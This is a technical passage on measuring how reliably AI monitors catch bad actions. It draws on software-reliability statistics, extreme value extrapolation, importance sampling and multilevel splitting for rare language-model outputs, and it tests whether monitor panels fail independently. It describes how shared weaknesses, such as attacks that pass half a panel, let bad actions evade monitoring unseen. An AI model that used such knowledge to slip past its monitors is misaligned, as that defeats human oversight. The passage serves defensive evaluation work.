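Aircraft engineers faced a much harder version of this problem decades ago. Flight-control software was required to have only about a one-in-a-billion chance of failing per flight, and Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that no feasible amount of testing could show that it met this requirement. For ten-hour flights, that rate means an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testing one copy would take over a million years to produce one failure on average, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel would take 114 years. Fixing bugs as testing reveals them doesn't shorten the work enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated one program's bug history and estimated that finding the last bug that mattered would take 42 years, even with tests running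 a thousand times faster than normal operation.

Redundancy can make a very low failure rate easier to establish if failures are independent. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program, the versions vote on each output, and the system fails only if at least two are wrong at once. If each version fails independently once in a million runs, the system fails about three times in a trillion runs. Testing a version to one in a million is demanding but possible, and the system's failure rate can then be calculated from the versions' rates.

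Butler and Finelli object that nobody has tested whether the versions' failure rates can be multiplied. The system fails whenever versions 1 and 2 fail together, so its failure rate is at least their joint failure rate. To claim three in a trillion, an engineer must know that joint failures are about that rare, which requires as much testing as the original claim. A rough estimate of the joint failure rate isn't good enough, because the rate isn't multiplied by a small number that would shrink the error.

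They also give an example of how a long test can mislead. Each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so if failures were independent, two given versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose the real rate is once in ten million hours, a thousand times higher. After 100 years of testing, the engineers would most likely have seen no joint failures, and they might well conclude that the versions were independent. Experiments can therefore refute independence when joint failures are common enough to observe, but they can't confirm it at the rates that matter for such systems.

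The same argument applies to large panels of monitors. The panel of 24 monitors would miss fewer than one bad action in a million if their errors were independent. But suppose one bad action in 100,000 exploits a weakness shared by half the panel, which is enough to let the action pass. The real miss rate is then more than ten times the one-in-a-million target, but a test on 10,000 independent cases would include no such action about 90% of the time.

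Monitors can be tested much faster than flight computers, since a developer can run three million test cases through a classifier in far less than a century. But the zero-miss rule needs three million independent cases, and more computing power doesn't make cases independent. Three million variants of 30 scenarios, at an intraclass correlation of 0.5, provide about as much information as 60 independent cases. Claims about misses too rare for 60 independent cases to rule out have to rely on something besides the count of misses, such as extrapolation from the monitor's scores or evidence from before the test.

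### Adding prior evidence when tests may be correlated

With Bayesian statistics, an assessor can use evidence from before the test by starting with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updating it with the test results. A full prior is hard to justify, because an assessor may have grounds for saying "I am 75% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000" but not for anything more detailed. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only those few beliefs, considers every prior that agrees with them, and reports the least favourable answer.

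Earlier work of this kind assumed independent tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) dropped the assumption, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2023) extended the method to test records with failures. The model of a test sequence has two unknowns, the failure rate *x* and the probability λ that a test fails if the previous test failed. If λ equals *x*, the tests are independent. If λ is larger than *x*, failures cluster, and at λ = 1 every test has the same outcome. The assessor expresses doubt about independence as a probability that the tests are positively correlated.

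Even a small doubt about independence can greatly raise the upper limit on a failure rate. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a program whose failure rate can't be zero passes 100,000 tests without a failure. An assessor who is sure that the test results are independent can put a 99% upper limit of 0.000047 on the failure rate. If the assessor allows a 0.35% chance that the results are positively correlated, the limit rises to around 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

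### How a clean record can lower confidence

The most surprising result is that a record without failures can end up supporting less confidence than a record with a few. To see why, take an assessor who wants to show that a monitor misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 bad actions. Before testing, the assessor is 75% confident that the miss rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and puts a 5% chance on positive correlation. For a record without misses, the least favourable prior consistent with these beliefs comes down to three possibilities:

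- The monitor is good, with a miss rate of 1 in 100,000 (75%).
- The monitor is inadequate, with a miss rate of just over 1 in 10,000, and the tests are independent (20%).
- The monitor is equally inadequate, but every test has the same outcome (5%).

Salako and Zhao's formula then gives the assessor's confidence that the monitor meets the target:

| Tests without a miss | Confidence if sure of independence | Confidence with a 5% doubt |
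|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 40,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.07% |

At first, the clean record raises confidence because it counts against the second possibility: an inadequate monitor with independent tests would soon miss something. But after 300,000 tests, even the good monitor should have missed about three cases, and the chance that it missed none is only 5%. Under the third possibility, all outcomes are the same, so an unbroken run of successes is unsurprising at any length. As the run grows, this becomes a better explanation of the record, and confidence falls.

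Ordinary mistakes in testing can produce identical outcomes. The program that generates the test cases may never produce the inputs on which the monitor fails, or the program that grades the results may record every action as flagged. In either case, another 100,000 successes would not improve the estimate of the miss rate.

Suppose the monitor missed two cases early on, far apart. This rules out the third possibility, that all the outcomes are the same. Weaker correlation remains possible, but it would make further misses likely, so a long run of successes afterwards is evidence against it. Confidence in the target can then approach 100%. Salako and Zhao show this for self-driving cars, with fatal accidents as the failures. Each failure means that the cars have to drive many more miles before confidence is high. The failures also help only if the prior probability of positive correlation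 is lower than the confidence in the engineering goal. Otherwise, a record with a few isolated failures leaves the conservative confidence at zero, however long testing continues.

Confidence never falls like this if there is some chance that the system is perfect, because perfection would explain an endless record without failures as well as identical outcomes would. Salako and Zhao consider perfection a realistic possibility for simple shutdown software in a nuclear plant, but not for self-driving cars, which depend on machine learning. It is similarly unrealistic for AI monitors.

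The fall in confidence reflects the assessor's weak assumptions more than the monitor's performance. The assessor was 75% confident that the miss rate was at most 1 in 100,000, and the least favourable prior places that whole 75% at exactly 1 in 100,000. If the assessor could justify some confidence in a much lower miss rate, the decline would start much later. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point out that such priors are not anyone's actual beliefs, and that a prior that is cautious for one claim need not be cautious for another. They also show that, for independent tests, the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer as the assessor specifies the prior in more detail. The correlation model assumes that each outcome depends only on the one before it, which is a poor description of 30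 scenarios with ten variants each.

Salako and Zhao's practical advice is still sound despite these objections. They recommend that assessors look for other evidence against the pessimistic explanations before running more tests. For a monitor, one simple check is to mix in some bad actions that it is already known to miss. If the grading program records those as misses, it isn't marking everything as caught. This check can't show whether the remaining cases are too easy. The operator needs new scenarios to test that, preferably from people who didn't write the first set.

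## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

A test with no misses can only give an upper limit on the miss rate, which is about three divided by the number of independent cases at 95% confidence. If the monitor outputs a score, the operator can learn more from the same test, because the scores show how close the monitor came to missing each bad action.

If a monitor gives higher scores to more suspicious actions, its miss rate is the share of bad actions that score below the threshold, in the lower tail of the distribution. Near misses, which the monitor flagged by a small margin, show how quickly bad actions become rarer as scores fall, so the operator can use them to extrapolate to the threshold. The formulas are simpler if the sign of the score is reversed, so that near misses have high scores and misses have scores above the threshold.

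### Extrapolating from near misses

The standard method is called peaks over threshold. The operator picks a fitting cut-off *u* that lies short of the alarm threshold *t*, low enough for a reasonable number of test cases to pass it. The estimate is

P(score > *t*) = *p*ᵤ × [1 + ξ(*t* − *u*)/σ]^(−1/ξ),

where *p*ᵤ is the share of cases that pass the cut-off, σ is a scale and ξ is a shape, both fitted to the scores beyond *u*. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes *p*ᵤ × exp(−(*t* − *u*)/σ). The factor after *p*ᵤ is the tail of the generalised Pareto distribution.

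The choice of this distribution comes from extreme value theory, which describes maxima much as the central limit theorem describes averages. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives the main theorem. If the largest of *n* independent draws from one distribution, once rescaled, settles into a stable form as *n* grows, that form must be Fréchet, Weibull or Gumbel. These correspond to a generalised Pareto distribution with a positive shape (a heavy tail), a negative shape (a tail that ends at a fixed point) or a shape of zero (an exponential tail). *Extreme Binary Classification* (2026) applies the theory to a classifier's false negative rate, which for a monitor is its miss rate. Its theorem assumes conditions under which the shape can't be positive, so it doesn't cover the heavy tails that would worry an operator most.

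Suppose a monitor flags all 1,000 bad actions in a test. Fifty of them, or 5%, pass the fitting cut-off, the scale is 1, and the alarm threshold lies 5 units beyond the cut-off. The estimated miss rate depends heavily on the shape:

| Shape | Estimated miss rate | Chance of no misses in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 100% |
| −0.1 | 0.00005 | 95% |
| 0 | 0.00034 | 71% |
| 0.2 | 0.0016 | 21% |

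The clean test is compatible with every row. Fifty near misses are also too few to identify the right one, because the standard error of a shape estimate near zero is about 1/√50, or 0.14. A 95% interval around zero runs from −0.28 to 0.28, and across that range the estimated miss rate goes from zero to about 0.002, even if the scale is known exactly. Counting alone gave an upper limit of 0.003, so the extrapolation hardly improves on it.

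The formula would help more if the threshold were further out. At 15 units beyond the cut-off, the top of the interval is about 0.00013, less than a twentieth of the limit from counting. But the operator has to trust the formula over three times the distance, with no data there to check it. Near misses that are variants of one scenario also contain less information than the same number from separate scenarios, so the interval should be even wider.

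A low fitting cut-off includes ordinary cases that don't follow the tail formula, while a high one leaves too few cases to fit, according to *permApprox* (2026), a method for calculating very small probabilities in statistical tests. One way to automate the choice is to fit the distribution at a series of cut-offs and test each fit. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) reports that a popular rule for combining these tests did well in simulations but lacks the theoretical guarantee its users want. The tests also examine only scores that occurred, so passing them doesn't show that the fit holds out to the alarm threshold. If no cut-off gives an acceptable fit, permApprox uses simple counting instead, which is a sensible rule for monitors too.

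### Forecasting the worst of many queries

The same theory can forecast how a language model will behave on the worst queries it receives. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this using the elicitation probability, which is the chance that one output to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour. A language model chooses its output partly at random, so a query that usually produces a refusal may occasionally produce a harmful answer. For a monitor that is itself a language model, the equivalent would be the chance that it misses a given bad action on one run, though Jones and colleagues did not test monitors.

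Their "Gumbel-tail" forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each query in an evaluation set.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which spreads out very small probabilities and still rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of how rare each one is. In a set of 1,000, the highest score is roughly a one-in-1,000 event and the tenth highest a one-in-100 event.
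4. Extend the line to the rarity of interest, such as one query in 100,000, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The straight line assumes a Gumbel-type tail. Under this assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log *p* by a constant. Suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the highest is 10⁻⁴. From the one-in-100 level to the one-in-1,000 level, −log₁₀ *p* falls from 6 to 4, so the constant is 1.5. Dividing 4 by 1.5 gives 2.67 for the worst of 10,000 queries, and dividing again gives 1.78 for the worst of 100,000. The forecast probabilities are about 0.2% and 1.7%. So a model that misbehaved at most once in 10,000 samples on any evaluation query is forecast to misbehave about once in 60 samples on the worst of 100,000 deployment queries.

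Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training. To save computation, most tests directly computed the probability of one specific harmful text instead of sampling and judging many answers.

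The comparison method fitted a normal distribution to all the scores ψ, including the ordinary ones, which amounts to treating −log *p* as log-normal:

| | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts below the true value | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The Gumbel-tail forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The forecasts are usually good but sometimes very wrong, and the method doesn't provide an error estimate to show which are which.

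The gap between the methods was much larger for estimates of how often a query's elicitation probability exceeds a set level such as 0.5. The Gumbel-tail error was about 0.8 powers of ten, and the log-normal error was between 3.3 and 4.0. In a smaller experiment closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key piece of information. The average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten.

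They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers each query once, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − *p*) over all the queries. Multiplying is valid because the model samples each output independently, given its query. The chance can be large even when every *p* is tiny. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 probability of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one is 63%.

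In all of these tests, the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same source. Real attackers adapt to the model, and Jones and colleagues want to forecast deployments much larger than the 90,000 queries on which they checked the worst case.

### Why the forecast can be too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind the straight line. The tail has to stay straight up to the size of the deployment, and the evaluation set has to include the kinds of input that produce the worst scores. The paper splits the forecast error into three parts. The first is noise from which inputs happened to be in the evaluation set, and with ten scores it tends to make the forecast too high. The second comes from curvature in the tail and can make the forecast too high or too low. The third arises when the evaluation set lacks a rare, dangerous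 kind of input, and it always makes the forecast too low.

In one constructed example, a model must keep a password secret, and specially optimised attacks make up 0.32% of the prompts. An evaluation set of 44 prompts contains none of these attacks about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contains at least one. If the evaluation set contains none, its scores carry no information about the optimised attacks, so no method of fitting a line to them would help. The panel of 24 monitors has the same problem, because scores from ordinary bad actions wouldn't reveal the weakness that half the monitors share.

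The error also occurs with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts labeled toxic from WildChat, a collection of user conversations, and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues had found underestimates only a third of the time, on queries that a model had generated from one instruction per substance. Those queries were probably much more alike than real users' prompts, so a sample of them would be less likely to miss a kind of input.

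Schwarzer and Niekum repeatedly split training prompts into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, calculate the forecast error, and fine-tune the model to reduce it. On new passwords, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary safety training. In a simulated maze with rare traps, it cut the error by a factor of 14, about the same as training for better performance alone did. A version that changes the model as little as possible cut the error on toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2.

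Training can make a model more predictable by making it worse. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without safeguards and with a fixed division of the prompts, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore blocks updates that would raise a prompt's risk score. They tested models of up to 8 billion parameters and scored only the first word or word fragment of each reply. It is unknown whether the training would work on a monitor, but it would be desirable for the same reason, because near misses are useful only if they resemble actual misses.

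### Importance sampling

Extrapolation does not require observing any failures. Importance sampling instead makes failures common in the test, then corrects the estimate for their increased frequency.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the bad actions that a monitor faces is a very long attack, and the monitor misses half of these and nothing else. Its miss rate is 0.00005, and a random test of 1,000 cases would probably contain no long attacks at all. The operator can proceed as follows:

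1. Draw test cases from a different mix, in which half the attacks are long.
2. Run the monitor on 1,000 of them. About 500 are long, and it misses about 250.
3. Give each miss a weight, its probability in deployment divided by its probability in the test. For a long attack this is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002.
4. Add up the weights of the misses and divide by the number of cases. The result is 250 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00005.

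In general, if *p*(*x*) is the probability of case *x* in deployment and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test, the miss rate is the average over test cases of

[*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × (1 if the monitor misses *x*, otherwise 0).

This estimate equals the true miss rate on average, as long as every case that can occur in deployment can also occur in the test. Random sampling would need about 6.7 million cases to be as precise as these 1,000.

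The saving depends on knowing which kinds of attack the monitor misses. Suppose the monitor also misses one in 10,000 short attacks, which triples its miss rate to 0.00015. The test contains about 500 short attacks, so it has about a 95% chance of including none of these misses, and the estimate will then stay near 0.00005. In the other 5%, the missed short attack has a weight of 2 and adds 0.002 to the estimate. The method is still correct on average, but most operators would get an estimate of about a third of the true rate, and a few would get one more than ten times the true rate.

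Calculating the weights also requires *p*(*x*), the frequency of each kind of attack in deployment. Operators rarely know this frequency for human attackers. This frequency is easier to determine for text generated by a language model, because the model assigns a known probability to every possible output.

### The low-probability problem for language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) sets out the problem that later work on language models took up. The task is to estimate the probability that a model's output has a given yes-or-no property, over a precisely defined distribution of inputs, when random sampling would almost never produce such an output.

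Wu and Hilton experimented on transformers (the usual design for language models) with one, two and four layers, far smaller than any commercial model. The inputs were random strings of tokens, the words and word fragments that models read and write, with each token drawn independently from a source such as English words or Python code. The rare event was the model ranking one particular token as the most likely to come next. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per source, then selected target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model.

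They tried two kinds of methods. The importance sampling methods searched for inputs that made the target token more likely and reweighted the results. The others extrapolated from the model's activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to an output. The more elaborate of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the activations for 65,536 random inputs and splits each into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which yields about 4.3 billion synthetic activations, and counts how many would produce the target token.

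Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation, and both did better than random sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the failure. If that search is too hard, the estimate is zero however common the failure is.

QLD gets its extra information by assuming that the two parts are independent. Pairing them freely is correct only if they are, and zero correlation doesn't guarantee that. Suppose each part is unusually large on 1% of inputs, never on the same ones, and the target token appears only when both are large. The true probability is then zero. The correlation between "first part large" and "second part large" is only −0.01, but free pairing puts two large parts together in one case out of 10,000. The independence assumption makes this estimate too high because the extreme values never occur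 together. For a panel of monitors with shared weaknesses, it makes the estimate too low because the extreme values tend to coincide.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026), which uses it for a different statistical problem, traces it to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951. It needs a score that shows how close a case is to failure. A typical run goes like this:

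1. Draw 1,000 cases at random and score them.
2. Set the first level at the score that the top 100 reach, and discard the rest.
3. Make copies of the 100 survivors and change each copy slightly. Reject any change that takes a copy back below the level, and accept the others by a rule that keeps cases in the proportions in which they would naturally occur above that level.
4. Repeat with the new set of 1,000, moving the level up each time, until it reaches the failure threshold.
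5. Multiply the shares that survived at each level.

If *s* is the score and the levels are *L*₁ < *L*₂ < … < *L*ₖ, with *L*ₖ at the failure threshold, then

P(*s* ≥ *L*ₖ) = P(*s* ≥ *L*₁) × P(*s* ≥ *L*₂ | *s* ≥ *L*₁) × … × P(*s* ≥ *L*ₖ | *s* ≥ *L*ₖ₋₁),

where the vertical bar means "given that". Six levels of 10% each make one in a million. With 900 new cases per level after the first, that takes 5,500 evaluations, whereas random sampling needs a million for a single expected failure.

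Multiplying the factors doesn't assume independence, because each factor is the chance of reaching a level given that the case has reached the one before. This makes splitting attractive for the panel of ten monitors, with the number of monitors that miss an action as the score. If the monitors are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 0.651, and the chances of going from one to two, two to three, three to four and four to five are 0.405, 0.266, 0.182 and 0.128. The product is 0.0016, which matches the binomial calculation. If the monitors are ten copies of one monitor, the first factor is 0.1 and the others are 1, so the product is the correct 10%. In either case, an operator who measured the factors would get the right panel miss rate without knowing how the failures were related.

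Step 3 is the difficult one, because the operator needs a way to turn one bad action into a slightly different one while preserving how often each kind occurs. The copies also descend from a small number of survivors, so the procedure may never find a second, unrelated weakness if none of the early survivors involve it.

A good score for a partly written output can be as hard to obtain as the final estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that the ideal score is the chance that the output will end in the rare event, which before the first token is the very probability being estimated. Training a model to predict this chance is no easier, because an event with probability μ provides, on average, only one positive example per 1/μ ordinary outputs. Practical methods use a rougher signal. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language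 Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the model's internal activations to identify partial outputs that seem more likely to end in the event, and devote more of their samples to continuing those.

### The best estimator depends on the cost of underestimating

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied multilevel splitting to Wu and Hilton's benchmark, again with probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. Text is hard to change in small steps, so they split on the model's activations instead. Their score is the margin by which the target token leads or trails the best other token.

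For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the target, so its estimate was zero. QLD's estimates were never zero, but they were too high, especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu attribute these overestimates to QLD's independence assumption. Their splitting method was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token, and it greatly underestimated the probabilities of some tokens.

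Whether splitting or QLD came out ahead depended on how the comparison penalised errors. With a penalty that treats a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate equally, splitting did better in the one-layer and four-layer models and at least about as well in the two-layer model. Wu and Hilton had used a penalty that is harsher on underestimates. For a true probability *p* and an estimate *q*, it is

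*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1.

The penalty is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. For hundredfold errors, the penalties are 94 and 3.6. QLD did better under this penalty because its errors were mostly overestimates. The penalty for an estimate of zero is infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's estimates using the known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. They propose a penalty that stays finite at zero and can be adjusted to weight underestimates more or less heavily than overestimates.

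An operator deciding whether to rely on a panel of monitors has more reason to worry about underestimates than overestimates. An overestimate might mean paying for a few unnecessary monitors, while an underestimate could mean relying on a panel that lets through many more attacks than planned. But Schwarzer and Niekum argue, about their own forecasts, that an overestimate of unpredictable size is not a reliable safety margin, and that a deployer can add a margin to an accurate forecast. This seems right for monitors too, provided that an accurate estimate is available. If it isn't, QLD's overestimates are safer than the results of a method that sometimes returns zero.

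The splitting method also assumes independence, since it changes activations according to a fitted distribution that treats their coordinates as independent, as Parulekar and Liu acknowledge. It can also find activations that no actual text would produce. The reference values are uncertain because an event with probability one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, which gives a standard error of 48%. All of this evidence comes from models with at most four layers.

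### Rare outputs from larger models

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied five models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, which their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. For each request, they estimated how often the model's random sampling would produce a harmful answer. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times. Across the five models, the figure after 10,000 answers ranged from 18% to 99.5%.

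Some of those may be grading errors, since another model judged the answers. If the judge wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests would appear to produce at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts, even if the model were perfectly safe. A failure rate can't be measured reliably below the error rate of whatever decides that a failure occurred.

Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed by using importance sampling with an unsafe version of the model being tested. They calculated the average difference between the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples and added it during generation, which made harmful answers more common. They then reweighted each answer by the ratio of its probabilities under the original and altered models. To keep the weights from becoming extreme, they could blend the two models or switch back to the original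 partway through an answer. Their method matched the estimates from random sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so a company testing someone else's model through an interface couldn't use it.

These estimates can depend heavily on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. An estimate for a single wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when many users make the same request in different words.

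They next used a set of evaluation queries to forecast the highest harm probability among *n* new ones. If a share *F* of queries have a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of *n* independent queries exceeds τ is 1 − *F*ⁿ. They split 7,725 reworded requests at random, with 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment, and the forecasts were accurate. But each request had 25 rewordings, so nearly every request would have had versions in both groups. The result shows that the method can forecast harm from new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than forecasting harm from new kinds of request.

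Splitting can work without access to the model's weights. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to estimate how often a prompt makes a model write at extreme length or repeat itself endlessly, which wastes computing resources. They generated prompts from random numbers, using a fixed procedure that turns the numbers into strings of 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a small separate model. Changing the numbers slightly tends to change the prompt only slightly, as splitting requires.

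Eshra and colleagues estimated the probability of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens as 0.00034 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, using 3,700 evaluations, and 0.013 for GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, using 1,900 evaluations. In 16 of 40 tests on openly available models, the behaviour was common enough to estimate from 200 random prompts without splitting. Their estimates agreed well with random sampling in the four settings where they compared the two, but they did not check probabilities much smaller than those they reported.

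The measured rate depended heavily on the source of the prompts. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B wrote at extreme length on 54.5% of the prompts that Eshra and colleagues built from the model's own vocabulary, but on only 0.93% of those built from the vocabulary of the small model Qwen3-0.6B. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer the numbers as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

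## Testing whether monitors fail independently

The panel of ten monitors misses 0.16% of bad actions if the monitors fail independently. An operator can check for independence by running all ten on the same bad actions and counting how often they miss together. But a test with too few bad actions will often not reveal a correlation large enough to make the 0.16% figure badly wrong.

### The joint-miss test

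The test has four steps:

1. Run every monitor on the same known bad actions. Record the results in a table with a row for each action and a column for each monitor, entering 1 for a miss and 0 for a flag.
2. For each pair of monitors, count the actions that both missed.
3. Multiply the two monitors' miss rates by each other and by the number of actions. This is the number of joint misses to expect if the pair is independent.
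4. Calculate how often independent monitors would differ from the expected number by as much as this pair did.

Suppose monitors A and B each miss 10% of bad actions, with a pairwise correlation of 1/11, or about 0.09. On 1,000 actions, the average counts are as follows:

| Result | Expected if independent | Average at a correlation of 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss | 10 | 18.2 |
| Only A misses | 90 | 81.8 |
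| Only B misses | 90 | 81.8 |
| Both flag | 810 | 818.2 |

The standard method for step 4 is the chi-square test. For each row, the operator squares the difference between the two counts and divides the square by the expected count, then adds the four results. The sum here is 8.3. If the monitors were independent, the sum would exceed 3.84 in 5% of tests and 8.3 in about 0.4%, so the operator can reject independence. For two monitors, the sum always equals *n*ρ², where *n* is the number of actions and ρ is the measured correlation. Here *n* is 1,000 and ρ² is 1/121, which gives 8.3.

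On 200 actions, the same correlation gives 200/121, or 1.7. Independent monitors would exceed that in about 20% of tests, so the operator has little reason to doubt independence. The evidence consists of three or four joint misses where independence predicts two. (With counts this small, Fisher's exact test is more accurate than chi-square, but it can't supply the missing information.)

An overlooked correlation of 1/11 between every pair of monitors raises the panel's miss rate from 0.16% to about 2.2% under a beta-binomial model, in which the miss rate varies from case to case.

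The correlation was about the same in Anthropic's comparison of 1,053 human testers with the auto-mode classifier. That test was large enough to detect the correlation (chi-square = 7.9).

### What the test can overlook

The figures of 8.3 and 1.7 are averages, and the results of individual tests vary around them. With a true correlation of 1/11, a test on 1,000 actions would reject independence about three times in four, and a test on 200 would do so about three times in ten. The operator would need around 1,600 actions to detect the correlation 90% of the time.

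Failing to reject independence is weak evidence that the monitors fail independently. If the measured correlation on 200 actions is exactly zero, the 95% interval still runs from about −0.14 to 0.14. An operator should report that interval with the test result and calculate the panel's miss rate using the correlation at the interval's upper end.

A panel of ten monitors contains 45 pairs, and averaging their correlations makes a small test much more powerful. When the monitors are independent, the estimates for different pairs are uncorrelated, so averaging divides the standard error by √45, or about 6.7. On 200 actions, the standard error falls from 0.071 to 0.011. An average correlation of 1/11 is then more than eight standard errors from zero.

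The average correlation can be close to zero even when one pair of monitors is strongly correlated. If one pair has a correlation of 0.5 and all the other pairs are independent, the average is only 0.011, but the chi-square for that one pair is 50. The operator should therefore look at each pair as well as the average. But 45 tests at the 5% level would produce two or three false positives on average, so the operator should use a stricter level for each pair, such as 5%/45.

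Even if every pair of monitors misses together as often as independence predicts, groups of three or more may not. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of bad actions and every pair misses 1% together, as independence predicts. All three could miss together on anything from 0% to 1% of bad actions. At 1%, the third monitor misses every action that the other two both miss, and the rate at which all three miss is ten times the 0.1% that independence predicts. So the operator should also compare the binomial figures with the number of actions that three, four or five monitors missed.

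The test also assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the 1,000 actions are 100 scenarios with ten variants each, and each monitor's misses have an intraclass correlation of 0.5 within scenarios. Even if the two monitors' weaknesses are unrelated, the variance in the number of joint misses is 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 × 0.5, or 3.25, times what the chi-square test assumes. Dividing the chi-square of 8.3 by 3.25 gives 2.6, which is too small to reject independence.

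### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers faced the same question about redundant software, in which several versions of a program vote on the output, an approach Butler and Finelli later criticised. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write 27 versions of one program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests.

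Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever a version crashed or any of its 241 results differed from those of a carefully tested reference program.

The individual versions were very reliable: six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, a tenth of the actual number. The difference was 100.5 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

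Some pairs failed together far more often than the total suggests. One version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one version from Irvine failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3. The Irvine version would therefore have caught none of the Virginia version's failures as a backup, although the Virginia version would have caught some of the Irvine version's.

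The programmers had made similar mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Others, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, tested for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. This mistake caused one version to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first also failed on all 37 inputs where the second failed. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

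Voting still helped. According to figures that Knight and Leveson later published, the average version failed on 0.07% of inputs and the average group of three on 0.004%, roughly 18 times less often. If the versions had failed independently, the expected rate for a group of three would have been about 0.0001%.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of redundant programs, and several of his former students attacked the study. They argued that it measured a casual student programming exercise, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the task was too small to allow much diversity. They also claimed that their own experiments, which used a more disciplined process, had found hardly any identical faults.

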